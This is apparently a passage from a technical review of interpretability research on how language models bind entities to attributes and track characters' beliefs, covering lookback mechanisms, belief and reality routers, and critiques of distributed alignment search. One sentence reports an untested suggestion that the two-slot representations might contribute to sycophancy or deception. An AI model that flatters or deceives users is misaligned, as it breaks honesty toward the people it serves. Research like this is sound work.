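The main experiment separates three cues that usually point to the same answer. In the original text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Tim. In the second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. The researchers copy the last token's activations from the second run into the original run, just before the model retrieves an answer.

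| Cue in the copied activations | What it picks out | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second fact | jam |
| Lexical | the name "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" itself | pie |

With twenty pairs or groups, the positional cue controls the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle it accounts for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and many of the remaining answers come from nearby entries. The cue becomes weaker in the middle as the list gets longer. The model then relies more on the lexical and reflexive cues, which pick out single entries precisely.

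The model needs the reflexive cue because tokens can't attend to later tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the activations at "Tim" can't record that Tim loves tea, so the model needs another way to find "Tim" when asked who loves tea. When asked about the last item in a group, such as what Tim loves, it relies more on the lexical cue.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combine the cues in a formula for the score of each entry $i$:

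$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

The indices $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the entries that the positional, lexical and reflexive cues point to. The positional term is a bell curve that widens in the middle of the list, while the other two each favour one entry. This formula's predictions scored about 0.95 for similarity to Gemma-2-2B's answer probabilities, where 1 means identical. An exact positional cue alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than spreading the probability evenly.

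Zhou's results suggest why models have difficulty with facts in the middle of a list. In lists of up to eight facts, the activations that represent later positions lie closer together, so the model can confuse them more easily, and the first fact is the easiest to retrieve. Removing an item seems to be similarly imprecise, since *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* reports that taking an item out of one box also makes the model less likely to name the contents of other boxes. For a story with a large cast, these results predict that models will make the most mistakes about characters introduced in the middle, and will often attribute a neighbouring character's fact to one of them.

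A model can still represent which task belongs to which name when it answers incorrectly. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave models eight pairs of names and tasks, then 64 random tokens, then a question about one of the names. In the 14 models that made enough errors to analyse, a probe for the correct task beat the 12.5% baseline on the wrong trials by almost 20 percentage points on average. When the researchers changed only the name in the question, the probe's reading tended to change with it, so the probe wasn't just detecting the last task in the list.

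The researchers then pushed the model's activations towards the probe's reading without supplying the correct answer. On a six-pair version of the test, this raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points across eight models. But it also made 3% to 36% of previously correct answers wrong, so the method works better as evidence that the information is usable than as a practical fix.

### Two characters on one token

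In the simplest version of these schemes, each token carries information about one pair. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) asked in *Slot Machines* whether a token can carry facts about two people at once. They wrote 10,000 prompts that each describe eight characters in turn, with four sentences per character. The sentences imply one of fifteen traits, such as "patient" or "brave", without naming it. They recorded Qwen3-32B's activations at the full stop of each sentence.

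An ordinary probe would look for "patient" in a single direction, but the model might use one direction for the character it is reading about and another for someone it has already left behind. Bogdan and Lindsey therefore built a probe with several classifiers, or slots, and a router that chooses among them. For character $e$ and activations $h_t$, the router weights the slots by

$$\alpha_{e,t} = \mathrm{softmax}(R_e^{\top} h_t)$$

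and the probe combines the slots' predictions:

$$p_{e,t} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{e,t,k}\, W_k^{\top} h_t\right)$$

The probe's slots had no preassigned roles, but one came to specialise in the current character and another in the previous one. Overall accuracy rose from 30% with one slot to 47% with two and 56% with four, compared with about 7% for guessing. The probe was almost always right about the current character. The averages also include characters from much earlier in the list, for whom it was mostly inaccurate, although the first character remained readable throughout.

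The two slots use nearly orthogonal directions, so the direction for "this character is patient" barely overlaps with the one for "the previous character is patient". The correlation between their weights was only 0.11. The same two slots appeared when a user and an assistant took turns describing characters. The slots depended on the order in which characters came up rather than on who was speaking, and this was still true when the assistant described itself.

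Bogdan and Lindsey next tested how Qwen3-32B uses the two slots, with short lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." When asked who came after Alice, the model uses the previous-character information on Bob's tokens. Replacing the activations there, and at the matching place later in the list, shifted the answer towards a different name. Replacing the attention keys had a larger effect than replacing the values, which suggests that the model finds Bob by searching for a token marked "after Alice".

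The model also uses the previous-character slot to detect conflicts between adjacent characters. Steering "cool" on Bob's token towards "the previous character is uncool" made the model more likely to report that two adjacent characters had opposite traits, and steering the other way made it less likely.

Direct questions gave a very different result. The researchers asked whether anyone in the list was tall, then edited Bob's tokens to encode that Alice was tall. This had virtually no effect, although the same edit to Alice's own tokens changed the answer. The pattern was the same when they asked for the name of the tall character. Alice's height can be decoded from Bob's tokens, and the model uses such information to compare neighbours, but not to answer a simple question about Alice.

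This limitation should matter when one token has to carry two bindings. Bogdan and Lindsey tested models on "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." At "food", a model must register that Alice prepares it and Bob consumes it. A model could reach 75% accuracy by storing one binding per object and guessing the other, so even that score would be weak evidence of success. Qwen3-32B barely beat chance, and much larger open-weight models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B, regularly made mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, recent frontier models at the time, were the most consistently correct.

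The grammar wasn't too hard for the models. Most were nearly perfect when each statement had its own sentence, and they did substantially better when the object came first, as in "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob." Bogdan and Lindsey don't know how the frontier models succeed. Those models may store both bindings at "food", or they may store one on the next token. The test required an immediate answer, but a model that reasons in writing could first split the sentence in two.

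Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that the two slots could help a model represent two perspectives at once, such as what a user believes and what is true, and so might contribute to sycophancy or deception. They didn't test this. Their slots separate neighbouring characters with different traits, but to represent Anna's false belief, a model has to track two colours for the same cup.

### Who has what and who knows what

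Binding gives a model a way to look up who has what. Of the possible designs for belief tracking, a shared store with labelled entries best fits the evidence so far, because an experimenter can move a label from one fact to another without changing the facts. But these experiments tested where people live, what they eat and what is in a box, and none required a model to work out what a character had seen.

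That difference matters for derived beliefs. If Carla watches Bob, the beer should keep his label, but the right answer about what she thinks is in the bottle changes from "unknown" to "beer". A model with only the bindings between people and the drinks they poured would have to give the same answer whether or not she watched. When she does watch, the model needs a way to connect her to a drink with Bob's label, and the lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues identified provide one.

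## How a question about a character's belief is answered

Prakash and colleagues traced how Llama-3-70B processes questions about Bob and Carla, from the names in the story to the model's answer. They found that the model repeats a step they call a lookback. In a lookback, a later token carries a copy of a label, attention finds the earlier token with the same label, and the model retrieves the information stored at that token. One kind of lookback connects a character to a drink that someone else poured.

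### The CausalToM stories

Existing false-belief tests were hard to use for this kind of work because models answered many of them unreliably and the stories tend to become incoherent when a researcher changes one detail. One BigToM story, for example, involves a flood and a gate that releases the water, and the rest of the story makes no sense if the gate stays shut. Prakash and colleagues therefore wrote CausalToM, a set of stories that all follow the template of the restaurant story, so the researchers can replace any name, container or content without changing the rest. They drew these from lists of 103 names, 21 containers and 23 contents.

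One version of the template does not specify who can see whom, so under the prompt's rules each character knows only what they did themselves. Three others add statements such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." Each story allows four questions.

| Question | No visibility statements | Bob can observe Carla | Actual contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does Bob believe the bottle contains? | beer | beer | beer |
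| What does Bob believe the cup contains? | unknown | coffee | coffee |
| What does Carla believe the bottle contains? | unknown | unknown | beer |
| What does Carla believe the cup contains? | coffee | coffee | coffee |

The researchers gave the task to 15 models, and only three, all tuned to follow instructions, scored above 80% both with and without visibility statements. Llama-3-70B answered 95% of questions correctly without the statements and 92% with them. The much larger Llama-3.1-405B scored 88% and 97%, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-14B scored 96% and 91%. Llama-3-8B, also tuned to follow instructions, scored only 35% and 9%, so the task is harder for language models than it looks.

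### Scoring a hypothesis

Prakash and colleagues wrote their hypothesis as a short program with a variable for each step, such as "the label of the character in the question". To test it, they set one variable in the program to the value it would have in a second story, and made an interchange intervention on the language model's activations that supposedly hold that variable. If the program describes the model correctly, both should give the same answer.

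The score is the share of story pairs for which they do. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the program with variable $A$, $\mathcal{L}$ the language model with matching activations $F$, $o_i$ the original prompt and $c_i$ the prompt that supplies the replacement. Then

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left\{\mathcal{L}_{F\leftarrow F(c_i)}(o_i) = \mathcal{H}_{A\leftarrow A(c_i)}(o_i)\right\}$$

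IIA is interchange intervention accuracy, and $N$ is 80 in each experiment. The useful pairs are those where the program predicts a different answer from the original, because a replacement that did nothing would score well on pairs where the program predicts no change.

The researchers first removed every case that the model had answered incorrectly. This was reasonable, because those cases can't show how the model reaches a right answer, but the results therefore describe successful belief tracking and provide little information about errors. The filter removed few cases for Llama-3-70B, but it would remove most cases on harder questions. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions about beliefs that each depend on a different event in the story. Four frontier models averaged 73.5% on questions about one character's belief, but 20.0% when the question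 nested four beliefs inside each other. When the models got a nested question wrong, they had often retrieved the evidence for a less deeply nested belief. A model might therefore make lookbacks on these questions too but retrieve the wrong information, which an experiment on correct answers can't show.

### Source, pointer, address and payload

A lookback has four parts. The **source** is a piece of information at an early token, such as the label that marks Bob as the first character. The model copies the source to two places. One copy, the **address**, goes to a token that also holds the **payload**, which is information the model may later retrieve. The other copy, the **pointer**, goes to a token later in the text.

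Attention then connects the two copies. At the later token $t$ and the earlier token $s$, a head computes

$$q_t = W_Q r_t, \qquad k_s = W_K r_s, \qquad v_s = W_V r_s$$

where $r$ is the residual stream and the $W$ matrices are fixed by training. If $r_t$ contains the pointer and $r_s$ contains the address, the query $q_t$ and the key $k_s$ can match closely, because the pointer and the address are copies of the same label. The head then brings back the payload through $v_s$.

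The model reads the story before the question, so it can label the information about the beer, leave it where it appears in the story, and retrieve it only if the question requires it.

### A question about Bob

Suppose the story has no visibility statements and the question is what Bob believes the bottle contains. As the model processes the story, it gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID. "Bob", "bottle" and "beer" get the IDs for the first character, the first container and the first drink, and "Carla", "cup" and "coffee" get the IDs for the second of each.

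At the token "beer", the model stores copies of Bob's label and the bottle's label, which together form an address. It also stores the label "first drink" there as the payload. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, the model retrieves their labels again and copies them to the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Answer", where they form a pointer. Because this pointer matches the address at "beer", attention brings "first drink" back to the last token. Prakash and colleagues call this the binding lookback.

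At this stage, the final colon holds the label of the correct drink, "first drink", but not yet the word "beer". In the answer lookback, this label now serves as a pointer. It matches the copy of the label at "beer", and the payload this time is the word itself.

| Layers of Llama-3-70B | Token | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | "Bob" and "bottle" in the story | their own labels |
| 33–38 | "beer" | Bob's and the bottle's labels, and "first drink" |
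| 34–52 | the final colon | "first drink" |
| 56 onwards | the final colon | the word "beer" |

The layer numbers come from replacing activations one layer at a time. A replacement works only at layers where the information has reached the token and later steps still depend on it, so each range has a first and a last layer.

To change the labels on the names and containers, the researchers used a second story in which Carla acts first, so the same words carry the opposite labels. They pasted the activations of these words into the original run and kept the activations at the two drinks fixed. This gave "Bob" the second character's label, so the pointer at the question matched the address at "coffee". When the researchers made the replacement between layers 20 and 34, the model gave the other drink, as predicted.

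They then repeated the experiment without fixing the drinks. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should stay the same, because the address at "beer" will change along with the pointer and the two will still match. The switch to the other drink largely disappeared. Damage to the activations alone wouldn't explain that recovery, as with Feng and Steinhardt's double swap of labels.

For the drinks, the second story had the original's two sentences in reverse order. The researchers replaced the activations at "beer" with those at "beer" in the reversed story, and did the same for "coffee". This changed each word's labels but not the word itself. Doing this between layers 33 and 38 made the model answer "coffee" to the question about Bob. It didn't in earlier layers, because the labels were not yet present at those words.

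The replaced activations also carry the swapped labels for first and second drink, which the answer lookback searches for later. Under the hypothesis as stated, the replacement should therefore keep working until about layer 52, but agreement was strongest only up to layer 38, a discrepancy that Prakash and colleagues don't explain.

The account of "unknown" is also incomplete. If the question is what Bob believes the cup contains, the pointer combines the first character with the second container, and no drink has that address. When the researchers swapped only the characters' labels, the answer changed from "unknown" to the drink, so the answer depends on the match. But their program has a branch for each drink and none for a failed match. Attention weights always add up to one, so a head retrieves something even when nothing matches, and it is not known how the model gets from that to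 "unknown".

### An answer that fits neither story

The best evidence for the answer lookback is the tea experiment, in which the researchers copy the activations at the final colon from the tea story into the coffee story. Carla acts first in the tea story and second in the coffee story.

Replacing the final colon's activations with the copied ones at layers 34 to 52 made the model answer "beer" in nearly every case, so the copied activations must have held something like "first drink". From layer 56, the same replacement produced "tea", so by then the final colon held the word itself. The model must therefore retrieve the word between layers 52 and 56.

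The answer "beer" is hard to explain in any other way. If the copied activations had held Carla's name, the model would have looked her up in the original story and answered "coffee". A general disruption could have produced almost any answer, so it wouldn't have produced the first drink almost every time.

Prakash and colleagues also got the same effects by replacing only a 20-dimensional subspace for the pointer and a 33-dimensional one for the word, out of 8,192 dimensions. They chose these subspaces using 80 story pairs and checked them on another 80.

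Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, found a similar pointer in a task without characters. In their prompts, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and an instruction then swaps the contents of R and S. They copied only the attention pattern of selected heads, meaning which tokens the heads attend to, from a prompt whose answer was in the first position. In Gemma-2-9B, this raised the raw score for "rabbit", the first object in the original prompt, by 6.79. In a control where the other prompt had different objects in the same arrangement, copying the pattern raised the score of that prompt's object by only 0.26. These heads therefore affect which token the model reads from but carry little of the content themselves.

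### When Bob can see Carla

The binding lookback alone can't explain how the model answers "coffee" to a question about Bob when he can observe Carla, because the token "coffee" carries only Carla's label. The model also can't add Bob's label to that token, because it processes the token before it reaches the visibility statement.

Prakash and colleagues propose that the model makes another label, which they call a visibility ID, at the visibility statement. This ID records who can observe whom. One copy stays at the statement as an address, and another goes to the tokens that follow as a pointer. The visibility lookback then fetches information about the observed character.

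To test this, they took prompts in which Bob can't observe Carla and pasted in activations from prompts in which the first character can observe the second. They predicted that the model's answer would change from "unknown" to the drink.

| Tokens with replaced activations | Layers at which the answer changes as predicted |
|---|---|
| The visibility statement | 10–23 |
| The question and answer tokens | after 31 |
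| Both | from 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, neither replacement works alone. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model has already made both copies of the visibility ID by this point but hasn't yet used them. Replacing only the statement changes the address but leaves the old pointer, and replacing only the later tokens does the opposite, so in either case the copies don't match. Replacing both makes them match again, and the intervention then works in these layers too.

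This is weaker evidence than the answer "beer". Replacing both sets of tokens replaces almost everything the model has computed since the events of the story, so it would be surprising if that failed. The gap could also appear if the model copied the information forward gradually, over several layers, because each replacement alone would then change only part of it, which might not be enough. It would be more convincing if a mismatched visibility ID led to a specific wrong answer.

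The payload's content is only partly known. The researchers stopped the second visibility statement from attending to earlier sentences, then allowed it again one layer at a time. Blocking either the sentence about the second character's action or the first visibility statement reduced the effect. Some of the loss in the early layers is probably because the second visibility statement must first retrieve the two characters' labels. But the effect stayed low beyond layer 15, where those labels should be in place, especially when the researchers blocked both sentences. They speculate that the payload is the observed character's ordering ID.

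If this explanation is right, the question about Bob and the cup would gain Carla's label, which together with the cup's label would match the address at "coffee". The timing also fits, because the visibility information reaches the question after layer 31, just before the binding lookback uses it. The model would still have to keep Bob's label available, since Bob still remembers the beer.

### Other models and longer stories

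The researchers repeated the replacement experiments on Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, with 80 cases each, and found the same sequence of steps. They had too little computing power to search for subspaces in these models, so they replaced whole activation vectors. The results are good evidence that the steps occur in the same order, but they don't show that these two models keep each label in a similarly small subspace.

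Most of the experiments involve only two characters. When the story had three characters, three containers and three drinks but no visibility statements, all three models could answer, and Qwen2.5-14B again used the binding and answer lookbacks. None of the models consistently solved the three-character stories with visibility statements, so there is no evidence for the visibility lookback with more than two characters.

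Short stories also favour labels based on order. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the positional cue unreliable in middle positions, and a story with two events has none. In a story with twenty events, the sequence of lookbacks would probably describe only part of what the model does.

### Ignorance and false belief

In the other CausalToM stories, as in the original restaurant story, characters may not know what a container holds, but they never have false beliefs about it. Every correct answer is either "unknown" or the container's actual contents, so the main experiments don't test false beliefs.

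Questions about ignorance are still a real test, because the model has to withhold the word "coffee" when asked about Bob, even though the word is in the prompt and is true of the cup. But without visibility statements, the model can do this by checking whether Bob and the cup belong to the same event. It never has to keep two values for one container, as it must when Anna believes that a red cup is blue. The experiments therefore can't show where the model would keep a false value, or how it would choose that value over the true one.

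Prakash and colleagues' only evidence on false beliefs comes from BigToM, and they call it preliminary. In the story about Noor, the pitcher first contains oat milk and then almond milk. When the right answer was "almond milk", they replaced the activations at the final token with those from an unrelated story whose answer was the first of its two states, "thrilling plot". Llama-3-70B answered "oat milk" when they did this at layers between 33 and 51, and "thrilling plot" from layer 59 onward. This is the same pattern as with beer and tea, at nearly the same layers.

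They also exchanged activations between true-belief and false-belief versions, which should switch the model's answer to the other kind of milk. Replacing the activations at the sentence about what the character noticed switched the answer up to layer 17, replacing those at the question did so after layer 26, and replacing both did so at every layer. So what looks like a visibility lookback can change an answer from a true belief to a false one, or the reverse.

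The pointer to the right answer seems to do the same job in both datasets, but the subspaces that encode it differ significantly. By contrast, Feng and Steinhardt's binding labels worked when moved between quite different texts. Llama-3-70B may have several versions of one procedure for different kinds of story. Until somebody explains the difference, a subspace from the restaurant stories is a poor tool for detecting or editing false beliefs elsewhere.

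### A labelled record, read at the question

Of the three possible designs, these results best support one shared store with labelled entries, combined with some processing when the model reaches the question. The labels at "beer" and "coffee" are in place before that point, and swapping them changes which drink the model gives for Bob. None of the results suggests a separate store for each character. If the visibility payload is Carla's label, then when Bob watches her, the model answers the question about him from her "coffee" entry, without making a second copy for him.

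While reading, the model stores something closer to a record of events than a list of beliefs. "Bob, bottle, beer" records who did what, and the model treats it as Bob's belief only when answering a question about what he believes. Oh and Demberg's box task, in which the contents change, is consistent with this. The models kept the original pairs after the swap instead of storing a new set of contents, and applied the swap when asked about a box. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* reports that probes on CodeLlama-13B's last token could identify whether an object was in the box being asked about with nearly 90% accuracy, while probes for the location of every mentioned object stayed below 30%.

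The visibility experiments can't show how much of this is a general preference, because the template in Prakash and colleagues' example stories puts the visibility statements after both events. If a story instead began by saying that Bob was watching Carla, the model could add his label to "coffee" while reading.

A belief that the text states outright may not need these steps. Steele and colleagues find that such a belief reaches the same value slot without a visibility lookback. They also suggest that their router, which selects between belief and reality at the question, may be close to the lookback's pointer, but haven't tested whether the two are the same.

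## Whether belief and reality are stored separately

Because Anna's belief is false, a model has to keep two colours for one cup, the real one and the one she believes it to be. The restaurant stories never require this. Steele and colleagues built their experiments around this conflict and found that the same directions in activation space represent both colours. Other directions, at the question, determine which colour the model gives.

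### The cup stories

The main prompt is the one in which Anna believes that a red cup is blue. The model then completes one of three sentences.

| Sentence to complete | Answer |
|---|---|
| "Anna thinks the cup is" | blue |
| "In fact the cup is" | red |
| "The cup is" | red in 75–100% of cases, depending on the model |

Other stories require the model to infer the belief. In one, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. Carol should think the cup is blue.

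Because the order of the clauses is random, the researchers can compare accuracy between the two orders. A large gap means the model is just repeating the last colour it read. A model could also copy the only colour available, so the stories with inferred or false beliefs always mention two. This control matters because, on a harder task about nested beliefs, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 94% when the text contained one colour and 28% when it contained two. Guessing between the two colours would give 50%.

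Base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, often answered the reality question with the most recent colour. A few worked examples at the start of the prompt fixed this. The examples used different verbs and sentence patterns from the test, so the models couldn't learn which clause to copy. The models then answered 82–100% of the belief questions correctly, and gave the real colour in at most 3% of cases.

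### Distributed alignment search

Steele and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find the directions that carry a colour. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DAS, which uses training to find the subspace to swap in an interchange intervention.

The researchers choose a token, a layer and a number of dimensions $k$. They start with a matrix $R$ whose $k$ columns are perpendicular unit vectors, so the projection onto the subspace is $W = RR^{\top}$. They then make the usual swap, bringing in the part of the activations inside the subspace from another prompt, the donor. Training adjusts $R$ so that the activations after the swap, $h_{\text{new}}$, make the donor's answer $y_d$ as likely as possible over $N$ pairs of prompts, where $o$ is the original prompt:

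$$\mathcal{L}(R) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p\left(y_d^{(i)} \mid o^{(i)},\, h \leftarrow h_{\text{new}}^{(i)}\right)$$

Training changes only $R$ and leaves the model's own weights fixed. It is short, taking about 150 steps in *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), a companion study of fiction, time and counterfactuals. The researchers then test the subspace on items not used in training, 72 to 96 of them in the belief experiments.

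Copying almost anything from a donor can change some answers, so the experiments include a control that swaps random subspaces of the same size. In the companion study, copying a single random direction changed 58% of answers, so a trained direction that changed 60% would have been barely better than a random one. In the colour-word experiments below, the random baseline was only 0–3%.

To compare two kinds of question, the researchers train a subspace on one and apply it unchanged to the other. Suppose a subspace trained on question A changes a share $p_{A\to A}$ of answers to A and $p_{A\to B}$ of answers to B, and a random subspace changes $p_0$. The transfer is then roughly

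$$T_{A\to B} = \frac{p_{A\to B} - p_0}{p_{A\to A} - p_0}$$

A transfer of 1 means that the subspace controls the other answer just as well as its own, and a transfer of 0 means that it controls the other answer no better than a random subspace does.

### Stated and inferred beliefs

Steele and colleagues trained one subspace on asserted beliefs, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue", and another on derived beliefs, such as Carol's. In base models, each subspace also controlled the other kind of belief, with a transfer of 0.74 to 0.97.

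The two subspaces have eight dimensions each but overlap in only about three. The researchers measured the overlap by finding the best-aligned pair of directions, one from each subspace, then the next best, and so on. The cosine for each pair ranges from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). The three best pairs had cosines of 0.53 to 0.59, and the rest were below 0.1. Even the overlapping directions are therefore only partly aligned, though some of the mismatch may come from DAS, which doesn't necessarily find the same subspace each time it is run.

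The overlap was less symmetrical in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version tuned to follow instructions. The subspace for derived beliefs still controlled asserted ones (0.89), but the reverse transfer fell to 0.47. The researchers suggest that tuning adds something specific to derived beliefs. If so, tuning doesn't do this in every model, because the tuned version of OLMo-2-7B showed no such imbalance.

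Derived and asserted beliefs respond differently to changes in the text. When the researchers changed which painter the observer saw, the derived belief switched to the other colour in about 99% of cases. When they added a sentence about who saw whom to a story with an asserted belief, the answer stayed the same in 100% of cases for Qwen2.5 and 95% for Mistral-7B.

Any model that answers these stories correctly has to switch, so the 99% is less informative than the stability of asserted beliefs, which shows that the models don't react to every sentence about seeing. Neither result shows how the model works out what Carol saw. Steele and colleagues attribute this step to the visibility lookback that Prakash and colleagues found, but here they changed only the text and didn't check the activations for the lookback.

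They also tested GPT-4o-mini on cases where the two sources conflict. If the text stated a character's belief about an object's colour and the character then saw someone paint it another colour, the model gave the new colour in 91% of cases. If the character didn't see the painting, the model gave the stated colour in 84%. When the text restated the belief after the painting, the model gave the stated colour every time. The model therefore doesn't always give the last colour mentioned or let what a character sees override a stated belief.

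### One slot for the believed and the real colour

The next experiment used the story in which Anna is wrong. The researchers trained a subspace at the colour word to change the answer about Anna's belief, then used it to change the answer about the real cup, and vice versa.

| Model | Belief questions correct | Reality questions correct | Transfer between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98% | 100% | 0.95 |
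| Mistral-7B | 96% | 97% | 0.89 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 90% | 97% | 0.87 |

Steele and colleagues summarise this as 89–95%, which slightly overstates the result for OLMo-2, where the transfer was 0.89 from belief to reality and 0.85 in the other direction. The result held at five different depths in Qwen2.5-7B, and with materials instead of colours in the 14B model (0.94). The 14B results are the most reliable because that model met the researchers' accuracy threshold on all five samples of stories, while Qwen2.5-7B met it on only one.

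If the model stored Anna's beliefs separately from the facts, transfer would have been much lower. The researchers conclude that Anna's believed colour and the actual colour use the same value slot, and that the slot doesn't indicate whether a colour is believed or actual.

"Blue" and "red" are separate tokens in the prompt, each with its own residual stream. They share a format but not a location, so the word "slot" can mislead. Belief and reality are therefore stored separately in that they sit at different tokens, but the model doesn't have one kind of memory for beliefs and another for facts.

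The value slot may also have little to do with beliefs. Every answer in these stories appears as a word in the prompt, so the slot could be the model's usual way of representing a colour word that it may need later. That would still count against separate stores. A better test would use a belief whose value the text never mentions. For example, if Anna sees Ben mix blue and yellow paint, she should expect green, but the prompt has no "green" token to hold that value.

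### The router at the question

If the colour words don't separate belief from reality, something else must, so Steele and colleagues looked at the last token of the question. Suppose the story about Anna's blue belief and the red cup ends with "The cup is", which the model would normally complete with "red". The researchers copy a small subspace from the last token of a different prompt, the donor, into the original. The donor might say that Ben believes the bowl is green.

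| What the copied subspace carries | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | red |
| The donor's colour | green |
| A selection of belief over reality | blue |

The models always gave the answer corresponding to "blue", never the donor's colour. The logic is the same as in Prakash and colleagues' tea experiment. Copying a subspace in the reverse direction, from a prompt about reality into a question that normally produced the believed colour, made the model give the real colour.

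Steele and colleagues call such a subspace a router. They trained one for belief and one for reality, and found that neither substitutes well for the other. In Qwen2.5-14B, using the belief router in place of the reality router produced 16% of the reality router's effect, and the reverse swap produced 1% of the belief router's effect. In Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, neither figure exceeded 1%. The highest figure in any Qwen run was 28%, below the 30% limit that the researchers had set before testing Mistral and OLMo-2, but not before the first Qwen runs. The two routers are also nearly perpendicular, with a maximum cosine of 0.19 to 0.28 between them.

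To check that the models also use these directions when nobody copies anything in, the researchers deleted each router from an otherwise normal run.

| Model | Question | Accuracy before deletion | Accuracy after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | belief | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | reality | 100.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | belief | 60% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | reality | 77% | 2% |

Deleting the router that matched the question moved the model's answers towards the other colour, as one would expect if the router selects between the two colours. Deleting the router that didn't match, or a random subspace of the same size, had almost no effect.

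*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports independent evidence that language models read out beliefs and reality separately. Mechanist is a system of AI agents that forms hypotheses about language models and runs experiments to test them. It tested the small model Pythia-1B on facts that models learn in training. For example, a prompt might say that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, then ask either what James believes or where the final really is. Switching off one attention head cut accuracy on belief questions from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on factual questions remained at 71%. Switching off three other heads cut accuracy on factual questions from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on belief questions to 100%, so the two answers seem to compete.

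### The default to reality

When the prompt ended with just "The cup is", every model in Steele and colleagues' router experiments usually gave the real colour. That answer is reasonable because the phrase most naturally refers to the actual cup, but the same tendency can cause errors on questions about beliefs. The 3B model that scored 28% was below chance because it kept giving the true colour. This fits Zhu and colleagues' suspicion that a strong signal for reality masks the character's belief.

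Models seem to need a signal to report reality as well as one to report a belief. When the researchers removed the reality router, the models' answers moved towards the believed colour instead of defaulting to the real one. The words "The cup is" probably supply the signal for reality.

In Qwen2.5-14B, the belief router had some effect on the reality question, while the reality router had almost none on the belief question. Steele and colleagues suggest that this imbalance may arise because reality is the default. But Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B have the same default without the imbalance, so this can't be the general explanation.

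### A tag that a probe can read

These results appear to conflict. The value slot represents belief and reality in the same way, yet Steele and colleagues found that a linear probe at the colour word distinguishes them with 100% accuracy at every layer from 1 to 28 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When they shuffled the labels, the probe's accuracy dropped to roughly chance, so it wasn't just fitting noise.

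The probe reads the whole activation vector, whereas DAS finds a few directions that change the colour in the answer. A vector can hold "blue" in some directions and "from a sentence about a belief" in others. Whether the sentence is about a belief or reality is easy to encode, because attention can copy forward "Anna believes" or "In reality" from a few words earlier. The probe already succeeds at layer 1, so it may be detecting little more than this wording.

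The model may use this second piece of information, which the probe can decode. When the router selects belief, the model has to find "blue" and not "red", so it needs something that distinguishes the two tokens. The information the probe reads could serve this purpose. DAS wouldn't find it at the colour word, because the researchers trained the subspace to change which colour the model reports, not which token it reads.

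Researchers could test this with an experiment like Feng and Steinhardt's label swap, exchanging the belief and reality information between "blue" and "red" while leaving the colours in place. If the model uses that information to find the right token, its answer should then be that Anna thinks the cup is red. If the answer doesn't change, the model must use something else, such as which clause came first.

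### Whether DAS could have created the result

DAS searches for directions that produce a chosen effect, and a flexible enough search can succeed even when the model doesn't use the algorithm being tested. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, researchers can match any neural network to any algorithm if there is no limit on how they translate between the two. They also did this in practice, including on a task that involves completing a sentence in which Kristi gives a mango to her friend Juana. They used nonlinear maps to match an algorithm for this task to language models with random weights, and the interventions worked in 100% of cases. The models couldn't do the task, so the interventions must have worked because of the maps.

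Steele and colleagues reply that they allow only linear subspaces and compare each effect with a random baseline. They point to results that an arbitrary fit wouldn't obviously produce, such as the finding that the two routers can't substitute for each other. They also deleted the routers from normal runs.

Restricting the search to linear subspaces helps, but linear maps can still find spurious features. In support of the restriction, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a variable of this kind nonlinearly. But in *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) searched Pythia-1B for a nonsensical rule that men take singular verbs and women take plural ones, so that "the woman next to the counter" goes with "are", and found a subspace that appeared to implement it. One direction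 in the model separates men from women, another makes a plural verb more likely, and the map combined the two so that changing the first also changed the second. Their maps were slightly more flexible than those of standard DAS, which had only limited success, but they also prove that standard DAS can find spurious features under stricter conditions.

The deletion test is the best answer to this. When the same researchers deleted a spurious subspace that seemed to control carrying in two-digit addition, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting the belief router reduced OLMo-2-7B's accuracy from 95.6% to zero. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) raised the concern that a swap can work by activating a pathway that is normally dormant. The deletion test addresses this concern too, because deleting a dormant pathway should change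 very little.

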